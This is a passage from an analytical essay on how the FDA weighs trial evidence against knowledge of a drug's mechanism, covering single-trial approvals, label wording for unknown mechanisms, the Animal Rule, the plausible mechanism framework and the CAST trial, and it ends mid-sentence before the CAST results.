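The FDA's warning makes sense because a false-positive rate of 0.025 means that 2.5% of useless drugs succeed in trials, not that 97.5% of successful drugs work. A regulator wants to know what share of successful drugs are useless, and that also depends on how many of the drugs that companies test are useless.

Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial has 90% power. Then 90 of the working drugs succeed, and so do about 22 (2.5%) of the 900 that don't work. About 80% of these 112 successes are real. If only 20 of the 1,000 drugs work, trials with the same error rates produce 18 real successes and about 24 false ones, so most of the successes are false.

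In general, with π for the prior probability, P for the power and α for the false-positive rate, the share of successes that are real is

πP / (πP + (1 − π)α).

For two independent trials, P² replaces P and α² replaces α. The table gives the results for P = 0.9. The last column gives the threshold a single trial would need for 97% of its successes to be real. The usual threshold gives that share when the drug has an even chance of working.

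| Prior probability | Real successes, one trial at 0.025 | Real successes, two trials at 0.025 | Threshold at which one trial gives 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 99.9% | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 99.3% | 0.0028 |
| 0.02 | 42% | 96% | 0.0005 |

The best case for the one-trial default in the table is a drug with an even chance of working. A second trial raises the share of successes that are real by only about three percentage points, which may not be worth the money and delay. The case is much weaker for a drug with a prior probability of 0.02, where a second trial raises that share from 42% to 96%.

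A company with a drug that is unlikely to work could also run one stricter trial. In a standard comparison of two groups, lowering the significance threshold from 0.025 to 0.0028 while keeping 90% power takes about 56% more patients, which is fewer than adding a second trial of the original size would take. At a threshold of 0.0005, the single trial needs about twice the original number of patients, roughly as many as two trials. A single trial would also lack the protection against bias and fraud that a second one gives.

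Low power also makes a positive result less reliable. With a prior probability of 0.1 and a significance threshold of 0.025, 69% of positive results are real if trials have 50% power, compared with 80% if they have 90% power. The less powerful trials miss more of the drugs that work and let through just as many that do not.

The calculation treats drugs as either working or not working, but in practice their effects vary in size. The prior probability that a particular drug works is also a judgement, and a company has an interest in making it high. The FDA accepts Bayesian analysis, in which statisticians include their prior expectations in the calculation, but it wants to agree on those expectations with the company when they design the trial.

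The main conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. The law lets a company leave a drug's mechanism unexplained, but if drugs with unknown mechanisms are less likely to work, the same trial result is weaker evidence for them, and the company may need a stricter threshold or a second trial to compensate.

### Whether biological knowledge raises the prior probability

Human genetics provides the best evidence on whether knowing more biology makes a drug more likely to work. If people with a certain gene variant are more prone to a disease, the gene is probably involved in it, and a drug that acts on the gene's protein has a better chance of changing the disease's course.

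Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested this on a commercial database of drug programmes. They took programmes that had entered the database since 2000 and matched each drug's target, usually a protein, with the disease the drug was meant to treat, which gave 29,476 pairs. They then searched genetic databases for links between the gene for each target and the same disease or a very similar one, and found them for 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%.

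Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as pairs without it. The figure rose to 3.7 when the support came from a catalogue of inherited diseases that mostly have a single-gene cause. The advantage also grew with the researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene. In most fields of medicine, it was largest in Phases II and III, where companies test whether drugs work, and smallest in Phase I. This pattern suggests that genetic support helps predict whether a drug will work.

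Other studies had similar results. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (2019), by King, Davis and Degner of the drug company AbbVie, found that genetic evidence more than doubled the rate of approval when the causal gene was clear. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that the odds of genetic support were about 27% lower for trials that had stopped early.

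But this evidence has limited bearing on drugs with an unknown mechanism, because Minikel and colleagues left out programmes with no known human target. Every drug in their sample had a known target, and those without genetic support still did much worse. The advantage came with evidence that the target matters in the disease, so a plausible account of what the drug binds to may help much less.

Most of the genetic links were also discovered only after the drug programmes had begun. The supported drugs' advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to companies favouring them, but the benefit of choosing drugs by genetic evidence in advance is harder to estimate. The review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* makes this reservation about the earlier studies. However, King and colleagues found that the association held prospectively for inherited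 diseases with a single-gene cause.

If genetic support raised the prior probability from 0.1 to 0.26, the share of positive results that are real, from one trial at the 0.025 significance level, would rise from 80% to roughly 93%. The 93% is a generous estimate, because the factor of 2.6 covers the whole path from Phase I to the market, and some of that advantage has already shown up in the earlier phases by the time a company starts its pivotal trial. Even so, a single trial would fall short of 97%.

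A drug with an unknown mechanism can still have a high prior probability of success. Nobody knows how lithium works, but researchers planning another trial of it in mania would have good reason to expect success, because earlier trials succeeded. The FDA draft lists early trials, results in related diseases and the effects of similar drugs as evidence that can raise expectations. A strong Phase II result, even without a theory of how the drug works, may be a better reason to expect success than a theory untested in patients. The FDA cites poor understanding as an example of why a prior probability might be low, and a company can answer with other evidence.

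### How many trials approvals have relied on

Long before 2026, the FDA was approving a growing share of drugs without two pivotal trials. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* covers 273 drugs and biological products that the agency approved for 339 uses in 1995–1997, 2005–2007 and 2015–2017. The share of approvals with at least two pivotal trials fell from about 81% in 1995–1997 to about 53% in 2015–2017. Over time, the trials supporting each use lasted longer but had less rigorous designs.

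*Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017* (Kaplan, Koong and Irvin, 2023) found that 19 of the 46 novel drugs approved in 2017, or 41%, had relied on a single trial. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026), members of the same group extended the count to every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024. They used the FDA's approval documents to identify the trials behind each decision, including closely related studies that the agency cited in its reasoning. The share of drugs with three or more trials fell from 59.1% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2024, when 69.4% had just one. The average fell from 3.41 trials per drug to 1.39 over the same period.

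The decline was somewhat uneven. The single-trial share was 76.5% in 2021, but Narayan and colleagues say the pandemic makes the figures for 2020 and 2021 hard to interpret. Counts also vary with the definition of a supporting trial. Troutman cites a separate analysis that put the single-trial share for 2024 at 66%. By either count, about two-thirds of new drugs were already reaching the market on one pivotal trial before the FDA made that its default. Prasad and Makary acknowledged that the agency had long been flexible, but argued that a formal default would still matter because defaults influence what people and institutions do.

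The number of trials is only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. One large trial with a one-sided p-value of 0.0006 gives about as much protection against a chance result as two trials that each just pass at 0.025. Califf told Al-Faruque that many of the heart trials he had worked on were large enough to meet the statistical standard of two trials. A small trial that barely passes is much weaker evidence than one of these, but it also counts as one trial.

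According to figures cited in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, most pivotal trials for drug uses approved between 2002 and 2012 enrolled fewer than 1,000 patients and followed them for six months or less. In 49% of the trials, the main outcome was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood value that researchers use to predict how patients will feel, function or survive.

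A surrogate endpoint weakens the claim that a trial needs no biology. A well-run trial can show that a drug lowers a blood value. Whether patients will live longer or feel better as a result depends on how that value relates to the disease, which the trial did not test. The FDA therefore expects scientific evidence for the link, and in its 2026 draft it prefers trials that measure the benefit to patients directly where feasible.

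## What drug labels say when the mechanism is unknown

A company that wins approval for a drug without knowing how it works must say so on the label. This requirement comes from section 201.57 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), which lists the contents of a modern label under numbered headings. Under heading 12.1, "Mechanism of action", the company must summarise the drug's established mechanism in humans at several levels, from receptors (proteins that respond to chemical signals) to tissues, organs and the whole body. If nobody knows the mechanism, the subsection "must contain a statement about the lack of information". The June 2026 edition of the Code still included heading 12.1.

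The FDA introduced this numbered format in 2006, and many older drugs still have labels in the earlier format. For those, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling* also requires the label to say so if the drug's "pharmacological mode of action" is unknown. The Code of Federal Regulations (1997) already contained this requirement in the same words.

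Under the FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016), a guidance document for companies, a label must include a statement that the mechanism is unknown if nobody knows how the drug achieves "the desired clinical effects". A company may therefore know which receptor its drug acts on and still have to write "unknown", because nobody has shown how acting on that receptor helps patients. If a drug works in different ways in two approved uses, the company has to summarise the mechanism for each.

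The rule for European product summaries is looser. Companies should describe the mechanism if they know it, but they don't have to include a statement about it if they don't.

### Limits on theory

Companies have a commercial reason to explain how a drug works even when the evidence is thin, because a drug sounds more convincing if its label describes a clear sequence of steps from molecule to recovery. In its guidance, the FDA therefore tells companies to avoid "speculative claims of untested" mechanisms and unsupported suggestions that a mechanism gives their drug an advantage over others. Both instructions are based on a general rule that labels must not be false, misleading or promotional.

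Suppose an older drug acts on five receptors and a new one acts only on the receptor that produces the benefit. The new drug's maker might want the label to say that it causes fewer side effects. This is a plausible prediction from theory, but that one receptor might turn out to cause most of the side effects. The company may describe the drug's selectivity if data suggest that selectivity affects safety or effectiveness. To claim in the label's section on approved uses that the drug is safer or more effective than another, however, the company normally needs adequate and well-controlled studies, as it does to claim that the drug works at all.

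The guidance also bars companies from describing a mechanism for any use the FDA has not approved. Otherwise the maker of an epilepsy drug could explain on the label how the drug ought to calm the brain circuits involved in anxiety, and so advertise it for anxiety without a trial.

Subsection 12.1 can include findings from animals and test tubes if they are helpful and clearly relevant to people. On older labels, a company generally needs a waiver to include such findings unless clinical studies have shown that they matter to patients. Makers of anti-infective drugs can include test-tube results without a waiver, but only directly after a sentence warning that the results' clinical significance is unknown.

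The standard of proof is lower for hazards. A company must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence that its drug causes a significant harm, even if nobody has definitely established the link. The difference makes sense because an unnecessary warning usually does less damage than a missing one, while a false explanation of how a drug works gives doctors confidence that the evidence does not justify.

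### Known targets and unknown mechanisms

Labels that describe a drug's mechanism as unknown differ greatly in how much they leave unexplained. The lithium label names no target. On other labels, the company names the molecule the drug acts on but cannot explain how acting on it relieves the illness.

| Drug and use | Target named on the label | Wording on how the drug helps |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium, bipolar disorder | None | "unknown" |
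| Levetiracetam, epilepsy | SV2A, a protein in nerve cells | "unknown" |
| Esketamine, depression | NMDA receptor | "unknown" |
| Xanomeline (with trospium), schizophrenia | M1 and M4 muscarinic receptors | "unclear", but "thought to be due to" activating the targets |

Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for levetiracetam states, "The precise mechanism(s) by which levetiracetam exerts its antiepileptic effect is unknown." It then reports that levetiracetam binds to SV2A, a protein on the small sacs in which nerve cells store their chemical signals, and that SV2A is thought to help control the release of those signals. Researchers compared levetiracetam with chemically related compounds in mice prone to seizures set off by sound. The more tightly a compound bound to SV2A, the better it prevented the seizures.

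This ranking is good evidence that SV2A is involved, because an irrelevant target would be unlikely to produce it. But the evidence comes from mice, and it does not show what changes in a nerve cell when the drug binds to SV2A, or why that change would stop a seizure. So Pfizer describes the significance of the binding as "not understood".

Esketamine, sold as the nasal spray Spravato, is a form of the anaesthetic ketamine. According to the label wording in CenterWatch's *Spravato (esketamine) nasal spray*, the drug blocks the NMDA receptor, a receptor through which nerve cells respond to the signalling chemical glutamate, but the mechanism of its antidepressant effect is unknown.

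The label that the Philippine FDA published for the same drug gives a theory of how it works. According to this theory, stress and other conditions damage the connections between nerve cells in brain regions that regulate mood. Blocking the NMDA receptor briefly raises glutamate release. The extra glutamate stimulates another receptor, AMPA, which increases the signalling that supports nerve growth, and this restores the damaged connections. The label attributes the theory to "evidence within the literature" and adds that esketamine, unlike other antidepressants, does not act directly through several of the brain's other signalling systems.

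On an American label, "unknown" can mean that researchers have a detailed theory but have not established it, so the difference between the two labels is not due to scientists in one country knowing more.

The newest drug in the table is the combination of xanomeline and trospium, sold as Cobenfy, which the FDA approved for schizophrenia in 2024. The FDA based its approval on two identically designed five-week placebo-controlled trials, with 470 patients in all. Guideline Central's *xanomeline and trospium chloride (Cobenfy) Drug Information* reproduces the label. Xanomeline binds about equally well to all five types of muscarinic receptor, which respond to the signalling chemical acetylcholine, but it activates two of them, M1 and M4, more strongly than the rest. The label calls xanomeline's mechanism in schizophrenia "unclear" and says the drug probably works by activating M1 and M4 in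 the brain.

The label describes trospium, without any such hedge, as blocking muscarinic receptors, mainly outside the brain. Trospium is included to limit the side effects xanomeline would otherwise cause there. Because physiologists know what these receptors do in the gut, the bladder and the salivary glands, naming the target explains most of what trospium does. Nobody has a comparable understanding of how the M1 and M4 receptors affect hallucinations.

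### How often labels give a mechanism

*What do we know about the mechanism of action of drugs* (Araujo, Kwon and Seoane-Vazquez, 2013) counts how many labels claim a known mechanism. It covers the 902 new products that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2012, of which 811 were drugs and 91 were biologics (medicines derived from living material, such as antibodies and vaccines). Two researchers read the labels and sorted each mechanism as known, unknown or hypothesised, and a third settled their disagreements.

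The mechanism was known for 67.6% of the drugs and 85.2% of the biologics, or about 69% of all the products. For the other 275 or so products that the FDA approved in those 33 years, the labels gave either a hypothesis or no explanation. The higher figure for biologics is not surprising, since many are antibodies designed to attack a particular molecule, or replacements for a protein the patient lacks.

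The differences between fields of medicine were much larger.

| Field | Products with a known mechanism |
|---|---|
| Blood and blood-forming organs | 95.3% |
| Hormones, except sex hormones and insulins | 94.1% |
| Infections | 92.9% |
| Muscles and skeleton | 45.0% |
| Skin | 31.4% |
| Nervous system | 19.8% |

Within these fields, the share fell to 6.3% for epilepsy drugs and 3.8% for a group that includes antidepressants and stimulants. The likely reason is that several steps separate these drugs' action on their targets from the benefit to patients. An antibiotic that stops bacteria from building cell walls kills them, and the infection clears. An antidepressant changes the signalling between nerve cells within hours, but patients often take weeks to feel better, and nobody can fully explain what happens in between.

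Araujo and her colleagues also compared drugs that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons with other drugs, and marketed products with discontinued ones. They found no significant difference in how often the mechanism was known in either comparison. This is mildly reassuring, because if ignorance of mechanism were a major cause of dangerous approvals, withdrawn drugs should have had unknown mechanisms more often.

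But the finding is weak evidence that mechanism makes no difference to safety. The study is a conference abstract and does not report how many withdrawals it covered or how large the differences were. Safety withdrawals are rare, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. Withdrawal is also a crude measure, because many drugs with serious risks stay on sale with a boxed warning, as lithium does. The researchers thought that not knowing enough about a drug's mechanism could lead to problems with both safety and effectiveness, although their comparison of withdrawals did not directly support this.

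The study also covers only drugs that the FDA approved, so it cannot show whether drugs with unknown mechanisms fail in trials more often. That comparison is the one that matters for judging how likely a new drug of this kind is to work.

### Whether "known" means more than a known target

These figures all depend on how labels are worded, and a "known" mechanism may often be just a known target. If so, doctors understand even fewer of their drugs than the count suggests.

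People do use the word "mechanism" loosely, and so does the FDA. When it approved Cobenfy, the FDA announced a drug with a "New Mechanism of Action", although the label calls the mechanism unclear. The drug's target was new, since earlier antipsychotics had acted on dopamine receptors.

A company normally has to name its drug's class on the first page of the label, in a sentence of the form "(Drug) is a (name of class) indicated for (indication)". The FDA's *Determining the Established Pharmacologic Class for Use in the Highlights* (2025) allows the agency's reviewers to accept a class only if evidence shows that it is known, "not just assumed on a theoretical basis", and relevant to the approved use. If no class qualifies, the company can leave the class out.

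Reviewers also assign each active ingredient a set of computer-readable tags, which prescribing software uses to sort drugs. One kind of tag is called "mechanism of action", but the manual says the tagged mechanism may or may not relate to the drug's benefit. The FDA keeps such tags because they can help identify drug interactions and other risks. For example, a drug that blocks a liver enzyme may make other medicines build up in the blood, whether or not blocking the enzyme helps the patient.

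A drug's class name can still mislead a hurried reader. Spravato's label introduces it as an NMDA receptor antagonist (a blocker of that receptor) for use in depression. A doctor who read no further could easily take this as an explanation of how the drug treats depression. The statement that its antidepressant mechanism is unknown comes much later, in subsection 12.1.

Labels can also understate what is known about a drug's mechanism. In the Araujo study, none of the anti-inflammatory and antirheumatic products counted as having a known mechanism. Yet pharmacologists have known since the 1970s that ibuprofen and similar drugs block the enzymes that make prostaglandins, substances that promote pain and swelling. Many labels with a "known" mechanism contain less explanation than that. Araujo and her colleagues concluded that the FDA should consider standardising how labels describe mechanisms.

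So the 69% probably includes some drugs for which researchers know little beyond the target, and the other 31% includes some that they understand fairly well. These errors work in opposite directions, and the abstract doesn't show which is larger. An explanation of how a drug works is usually partial, because it is a chain of steps from the target to the patient and researchers may have established only some of them. The regulation allows for this by calling for an account at each level from the receptor to the whole body, but it does not specify how many levels a company must cover before it can call the mechanism known.

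### What the admission does for prescribers

Stating on the label that a drug's mechanism is unknown is useful mainly because it warns doctors against reasoning from theory. If nobody knows whether esketamine relieves depression by blocking the NMDA receptor, a doctor has no good reason to expect another NMDA blocker to do the same, and can't infer from the target alone that esketamine will help in a different illness.

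A label's statement that the mechanism is unknown does not mean that the evidence of benefit is weak. If the FDA wants a stricter statistical threshold because the biology is poorly understood, it sets that threshold for the trials, not in the label.

A label can also give detailed practical advice when the mechanism is unknown. The levetiracetam label of March 2025 advises doctors to reduce the dose for patients with poor kidney function, because the kidneys clear the drug, and to stop the drug gradually, because sudden withdrawal can bring on seizures. It also warns of suicidal thoughts and behaviour because, in 199 placebo-controlled trials of 11 epilepsy drugs, these occurred in 0.43% of the 27,863 patients on the drugs and 0.24% of the 16,029 on placebo. That is about one extra case for every 530 patients treated.

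The risk was generally consistent across the 11 drugs, even though they work in different ways. According to the label, this suggests that the risk applies to every epilepsy drug, whatever its mechanism. Nobody had to explain the effect to detect it or warn doctors about it, although an explanation might have helped them predict which patients were most at risk.

The admission is a weak warning. Labels use the same word, "unknown", for lithium, whose label names no target, and for levetiracetam, which has a named target and supporting evidence from mice, so a doctor has to read the rest of the subsection to learn how large the gap is. Many doctors will not read that far. The first page of a label, which the FDA calls the Highlights, must include the main warnings, the dose and the common side effects, but the regulation does not require it to mention that the mechanism is unknown.

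The caveat can also disappear when other people summarise the label. UNC School of Medicine's *Xanomeline and trospium chloride (Cobenfy™)* (2026), a reference sheet for clinicians, states as fact that xanomeline works by acting on M1 and M4 receptors, which reduces dopamine release in a part of the brain called the striatum. The manufacturer's website for Cobenfy tells patients only that the drug "is thought to work" by activating muscarinic receptors. The FDA regulates what companies claim about their drugs but not what a medical school teaches, which may explain why only the manufacturer kept the caveat.

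Finally, the label rule does not require anyone to find out how a drug works. A company can comply indefinitely by stating that the mechanism is unknown. A developer could satisfy a similar rule for AI models by stating that it cannot explain their behaviour. Levetiracetam has been on the American market since 1999, and its mechanism is still officially unknown. Araujo and her colleagues wanted the FDA to encourage companies to keep studying how their drugs work after approval. Once a drug is selling, a company has little commercial reason to do so unless the answer might lead to a better drug or a new use.

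## When drug law does ask for a mechanism

Drug law has no general requirement to explain a mechanism, but the FDA usually asks for some understanding of the disease and the drug when a company cannot run controlled trials in patients, or can run only a weaker version of them. These exceptions suggest that the less a company can test a treatment on people, the more it has to know about how the treatment works.

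### The Animal Rule

Nobody can ethically expose volunteers to nerve gas or infect them with smallpox to test a treatment. Attacks and outbreaks are also too rare and chaotic for researchers to rely on trials among the victims. The FDA proposed a rule for such cases in 1999 and finalized it in May 2002, after letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States. *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002), usually known as the Animal Rule, lets a company use animal studies to prove that a drug works, but still requires it to test the drug's safety in people.

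The rule covers only treatments for serious conditions caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances that kill or permanently disable people. A company can use it only if trials of effectiveness in people would be unethical, field trials after an exposure are not feasible, and no other route to approval is open. It then has to meet four conditions:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does its harm and how the product prevents or reduces that harm.
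2. The product works in more than one animal species whose response should predict the human one. A single species is enough if researchers have studied it thoroughly as a model for people.
3. The outcome in the animals clearly relates to the benefit that people need, which is generally survival or the prevention of major illness.
4. Data from animals and people on how the body handles the drug, and how the drug affects the body, make it possible to choose an effective human dose.

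One commenter asked the FDA to drop the first condition because it is hard to say when anyone understands something "reasonably well". The FDA refused, but agreed that a treatment can work before anyone can explain it. Quinine and Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine came into use before doctors accepted that germs cause disease. The agency confirmed that a company with human trials does not generally have to show "how or why" its product is safe and effective. A company with only animal studies does have to show this, because understanding the mechanism gives some assurance that the results apply to people.

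The FDA was worried that results in animals might not apply to people. Getting the same result twice in one species suggests that the result is probably real, but does not show that people would respond as the animals did. The FDA noted "countless examples" of treatments that had worked in animals and then failed in people. Testing in a second species and knowing the mechanism both help with this problem. A developer that tests an AI model only in artificial settings similarly does not show how the model would behave in real use.

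The agency did not specify how much a company has to understand. It said the understanding required would be a matter of judgement, and could range from a complete account of what the poison and the antidote do inside cells to something less complete.

In 2002 the FDA expected about one application every three years. The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* lists 19 approvals, beginning in 2003 with pyridostigmine, which soldiers take before possible exposure to the nerve agent soman. The others are for cyanide poisoning, botulism, anthrax, plague, smallpox and radiation sickness.

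### Approving a smallpox drug without smallpox patients

Tecovirimat, sold as TPOXX, became the first approved drug for smallpox in July 2018, almost four decades after the disease was eradicated. It blocks VP37, a protein the smallpox virus needs to wrap new virus particles in an outer envelope. Without the envelope, the particles do not spread well from cell to cell. The related viruses that cause monkeypox and rabbitpox have nearly the same protein.

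That similarity was essential, because the animals in the main studies did not have smallpox. The smallpox virus naturally infects only humans and is hard to study in other species. Researchers instead gave macaques monkeypox and rabbits rabbitpox, in doses that were lethal without treatment. When treatment began on the fourth day, 15 of 17 macaques survived, compared with none of 16 on placebo. Only three of six macaques survived when treatment began on the sixth day. Among the rabbits, 16 of 18 survived on the drug, compared with none of 10 on placebo.

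To choose a human dose, the company compared drug levels in the blood of animals and healthy people. The approved dose produces higher levels in people than those that protected the animals. The company tested safety in 359 healthy volunteers.

The animal studies show that tecovirimat works against two relatives of the smallpox virus, but they are not direct evidence that it works against smallpox. That part of the case therefore depends on the drug's mechanism. The main reason to expect it to work against smallpox is the protein that all three viruses share.

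Outbreaks of mpox, the human disease caused by the monkeypox virus, later allowed a partial test of tecovirimat. A trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo randomly assigned 597 patients to the drug or a placebo. The US National Institutes of Health, which co-sponsored the trial, announced in August 2024 that the drug had not made patients' lesions heal faster. An international trial in patients with a milder strain of the virus also found no benefit.

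These trials do not show that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox. Only 1.7% of the Congolese patients died, so the trial provided little evidence about survival, which was the outcome measured in the animals. Many patients may also have started treatment too late. But the macaques had been infected with the same virus as these patients, and the drug's target was the same. The drug had a well-understood mechanism and excellent results in two species, yet it did not speed recovery in people who caught the disease.

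Under the Animal Rule, the FDA addresses this uncertainty by requiring companies to tell patients that the evidence of effectiveness comes from animals alone, and to study the drug in people if an emergency makes that feasible and ethical.

### A treatment for one child

Some treatments are hard to test because almost nobody has the disease. KJ Muldoon was born in Pennsylvania in 2024 with a severe deficiency of CPS1, a liver enzyme that helps the body remove ammonia. Without it, ammonia builds up and can damage the brain or kill. Doctors in Philadelphia designed a gene-editing treatment to correct one of his two faulty copies of the CPS1 gene. OTS (2026), a scientific society for drugs made from DNA and RNA, reports that he was on the liver transplant list and that the FDA cleared the experimental treatment after one week of review.

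He received three doses in early 2025. Afterwards he could eat more protein, which the body breaks down into ammonia, and he needed less medicine to control his ammonia levels. His doctors did not take a liver biopsy, because of the risk to him, so they inferred from these improvements that the editing had worked.

This treatment was made for one patient's mutation, so a randomised trial was impossible. In *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, Prasad and Makary (2025) proposed that a manufacturer of such treatments could move towards approval after succeeding with several consecutive patients, each given a different custom-made treatment. Counting consecutive patients matters because a company could otherwise report only its successes.

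The FDA set out the details in February 2026 in a draft guidance, the FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It mainly discusses gene editing and drugs that act on RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions, though other treatments may also qualify. The framework has five elements:

1. A specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality has a clear connection to the disease.
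2. The treatment acts on that abnormality or on something close to it in the chain of causes.
3. Doctors know how the disease progresses in untreated patients.
4. Tests confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target.
5. Patients do better.

The first, second and fourth elements concern mechanism, and go well beyond what the FDA asked of lithium. But a good explanation is not enough without the fifth element. The FDA says companies still need substantial evidence of effectiveness, and expects it to come from one adequate and well-controlled investigation plus confirmatory evidence. It also wants companies to justify not running a randomised trial and to specify their outcome measures and analysis in advance.

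There is usually no placebo group, so companies can compare each patient's progress with their condition before treatment and with records of untreated people. These comparisons are most convincing when the effect is large and rapid. If the disease worsens slowly or unpredictably, a patient could have a good year by chance, so the company needs much better records or a longer study.

Mechanism matters most after the first approval. A gene editor has a guide that directs it to a particular stretch of DNA, and a company can change the guide to target another mutation in the same gene. Under the draft, the company could add the new version to its existing licence even if nobody with that mutation had been in the trial. It would need laboratory evidence that the new version edits the right place, a check for edits elsewhere, and a "highly supported" mechanism. This is the closest the FDA has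 come to approving a product based on an understanding of how it works, though that understanding would build on results from similar patients.

### Reactions to the framework

Patient organisations and others welcomed the 2025 proposal, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. RAPS, a society for regulatory affairs professionals, reported that the FDA received 154 comments on the draft. Several groups wanted the agency to extend the framework to diseases that are not extremely rare, while companies asked for clearer rules on manufacturing.

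Lawyers have been more cautious about how much will change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) points out that the FDA first called the framework a "pathway" but did not create a new pathway or legal standard. Many rare diseases will not qualify until researchers have better records of how the diseases progress without treatment. The firm also suggests that companies ask how to design a first study in people as an adequate and well-controlled investigation, and how the FDA will enforce promises to collect more data after approval.

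In *Does The FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway Revolutionize The Way All Risks Are Analyzed?*, Witcher makes the broader claim that the framework moves the main source of evidence from data to mechanism. That overstates the change for a first approval, which still depends on patients getting better. It is closer to the truth for later versions of a gene editor.

The obvious objection to the framework is that a handful of patients can reveal only large benefits and common harms. If a treatment seriously injures one patient in 50, a study of ten patients has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of including no such injury. The FDA acknowledges that safety data will be limited and says it will probably require more after approval. The argument for accepting this risk is that these patients have severe diseases with few or no treatments, and there are too few of them for a large trial.

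The framework is still a draft. In October 2026 the FDA added a companion draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), which covers licence applications and managing products after approval. Comments on it closed on 27 November.

### Mechanism in place of a second trial

Evidence about mechanism can also help a company with a more conventional drug. In its June 2026 draft on substantial evidence, the FDA says this evidence may serve as confirmatory evidence alongside a single adequate and well-controlled investigation. It could come from laboratory work or a clinical trial that measured the drug's biological effect.

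The conditions are strict. Scientists should understand the disease well, and the company should clearly understand its drug's mechanism and show that the drug acts directly on a main driver of the disease. The FDA's example is a disease caused by a defect in one gene or enzyme, treated with a drug that corrects the defect. Levetiracetam would probably not qualify as an epilepsy treatment, because the link between its target and seizure prevention is still unclear.

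The FDA also discusses this option under "regulatory flexibility", which it reserves for settings such as rare or deadly diseases without good treatments. That is narrower than what Prasad and Makary suggested in February, when they listed "mechanistic science" among the general sources of confirmatory evidence, as Arnold & Porter report.

Evidence about mechanism would have to be far stronger than an ordinary genetic link to replace a second trial. With 90% power and a false-positive rate of 0.025, a successful trial multiplies the odds that a drug works by 0.9/0.025, or 36. Human genetic evidence might justify raising a drug's prior probability from 0.1 to roughly 0.26, which multiplies the odds by only about three. Proof that a drug corrects the sole cause of a disease might be strong enough to replace a trial, but a plausible theory about a receptor would not be.

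Under the 2010 law on biosimilars, which are close copies of approved biologics, a copy must work by the same mechanism as the original, but only to the extent that the original's mechanism is known.

### Surrogate endpoints as partial explanations

The FDA relies on causal reasoning much more often when it approves drugs on surrogate endpoints. A company may take years to show that a cancer drug prolongs life, but only months to show that it shrinks tumours. In 1992, under pressure from the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. A drug qualifies if it improves a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients.

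As with any surrogate endpoint, the evidence linking the measurement to the benefit has to come from outside the trial, for example from the biology of the disease or the results of earlier drugs. The FDA says that judging such a biological marker requires understanding where it sits in the causal pathway of the disease and how the drug's effect relates to the disease process, but the agency does not require a complete account of how the drug works.

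Some surrogates are so well supported by evidence that the FDA accepts them for ordinary approval. Blood pressure is one, because many trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. A surrogate for accelerated approval has less support, so the company normally has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA can withdraw approval if that trial fails or if the company does not run it diligently.

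In August 2000, the FDA approved ciprofloxacin for people who had inhaled anthrax, based on several kinds of indirect evidence. The agency explains that in human studies, the antibiotic reached blood levels at or above those associated with survival in infected animals. Doctors also knew that ciprofloxacin cured other bacterial infections in people. The FDA could therefore use blood levels as a surrogate for survival, with animal studies supporting the link.

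### How well the pattern holds

| Route to approval | What the company tests in people | What it has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | Benefit to patients, in controlled trials | Nothing about mechanism |
| One trial plus mechanistic evidence | Benefit to patients, in one controlled trial | The disease, and how the drug acts on its main cause |
| Accelerated approval | Effect on a surrogate endpoint | Why the surrogate should predict benefit |
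| Plausible mechanism framework | Benefit to a few patients, usually without a placebo group | The cause of the disease, and whether the treatment reached its target |
| New version of an approved gene editor | Possibly nothing for the new mutation | Why the new version should work like the tested ones |
| Animal Rule | Safety and blood levels | How the harm arises and how the product prevents it |

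Companies that provide less evidence of benefit in people generally have to understand more about how the drug works, though the pattern is not exact. Companies using accelerated approval could often test for a real benefit before approval, but the FDA lets them do it later because seriously ill patients would otherwise have to wait. The makers of biosimilars may run few clinical trials of their own and still not know the mechanism, because most of the evidence comes from detailed laboratory comparisons with the original drug.

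The FDA asks for an understanding of how a drug works when the evidence doesn't come directly from the patients and outcomes that matter. The company then needs a reason to think that a result in macaques will hold in people, that a change on a tumour scan predicts longer survival, or that a drug that works against one mutation will work against another. Knowledge of the mechanism can provide that reason.

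The FDA also tolerates more uncertainty when patients have no alternative, so it may approve a drug based on a good explanation of how it works and a weak trial, even if that evidence is not as strong as two good trials.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Causal reasoning can also go badly wrong. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra beats. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats very effectively, so many doctors prescribed them to prevent sudden death. Some thought it unethical to give such patients a placebo.

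The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. It enrolled heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. The investigators first gave every patient active drugs to find one that suppressed the beats. Only patients whose extra beats fell sharply entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

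In April 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, because more patients were dying on the drugs. The final report, which Echt and colleagues published in 1991, gave these totals after an average of ten months:

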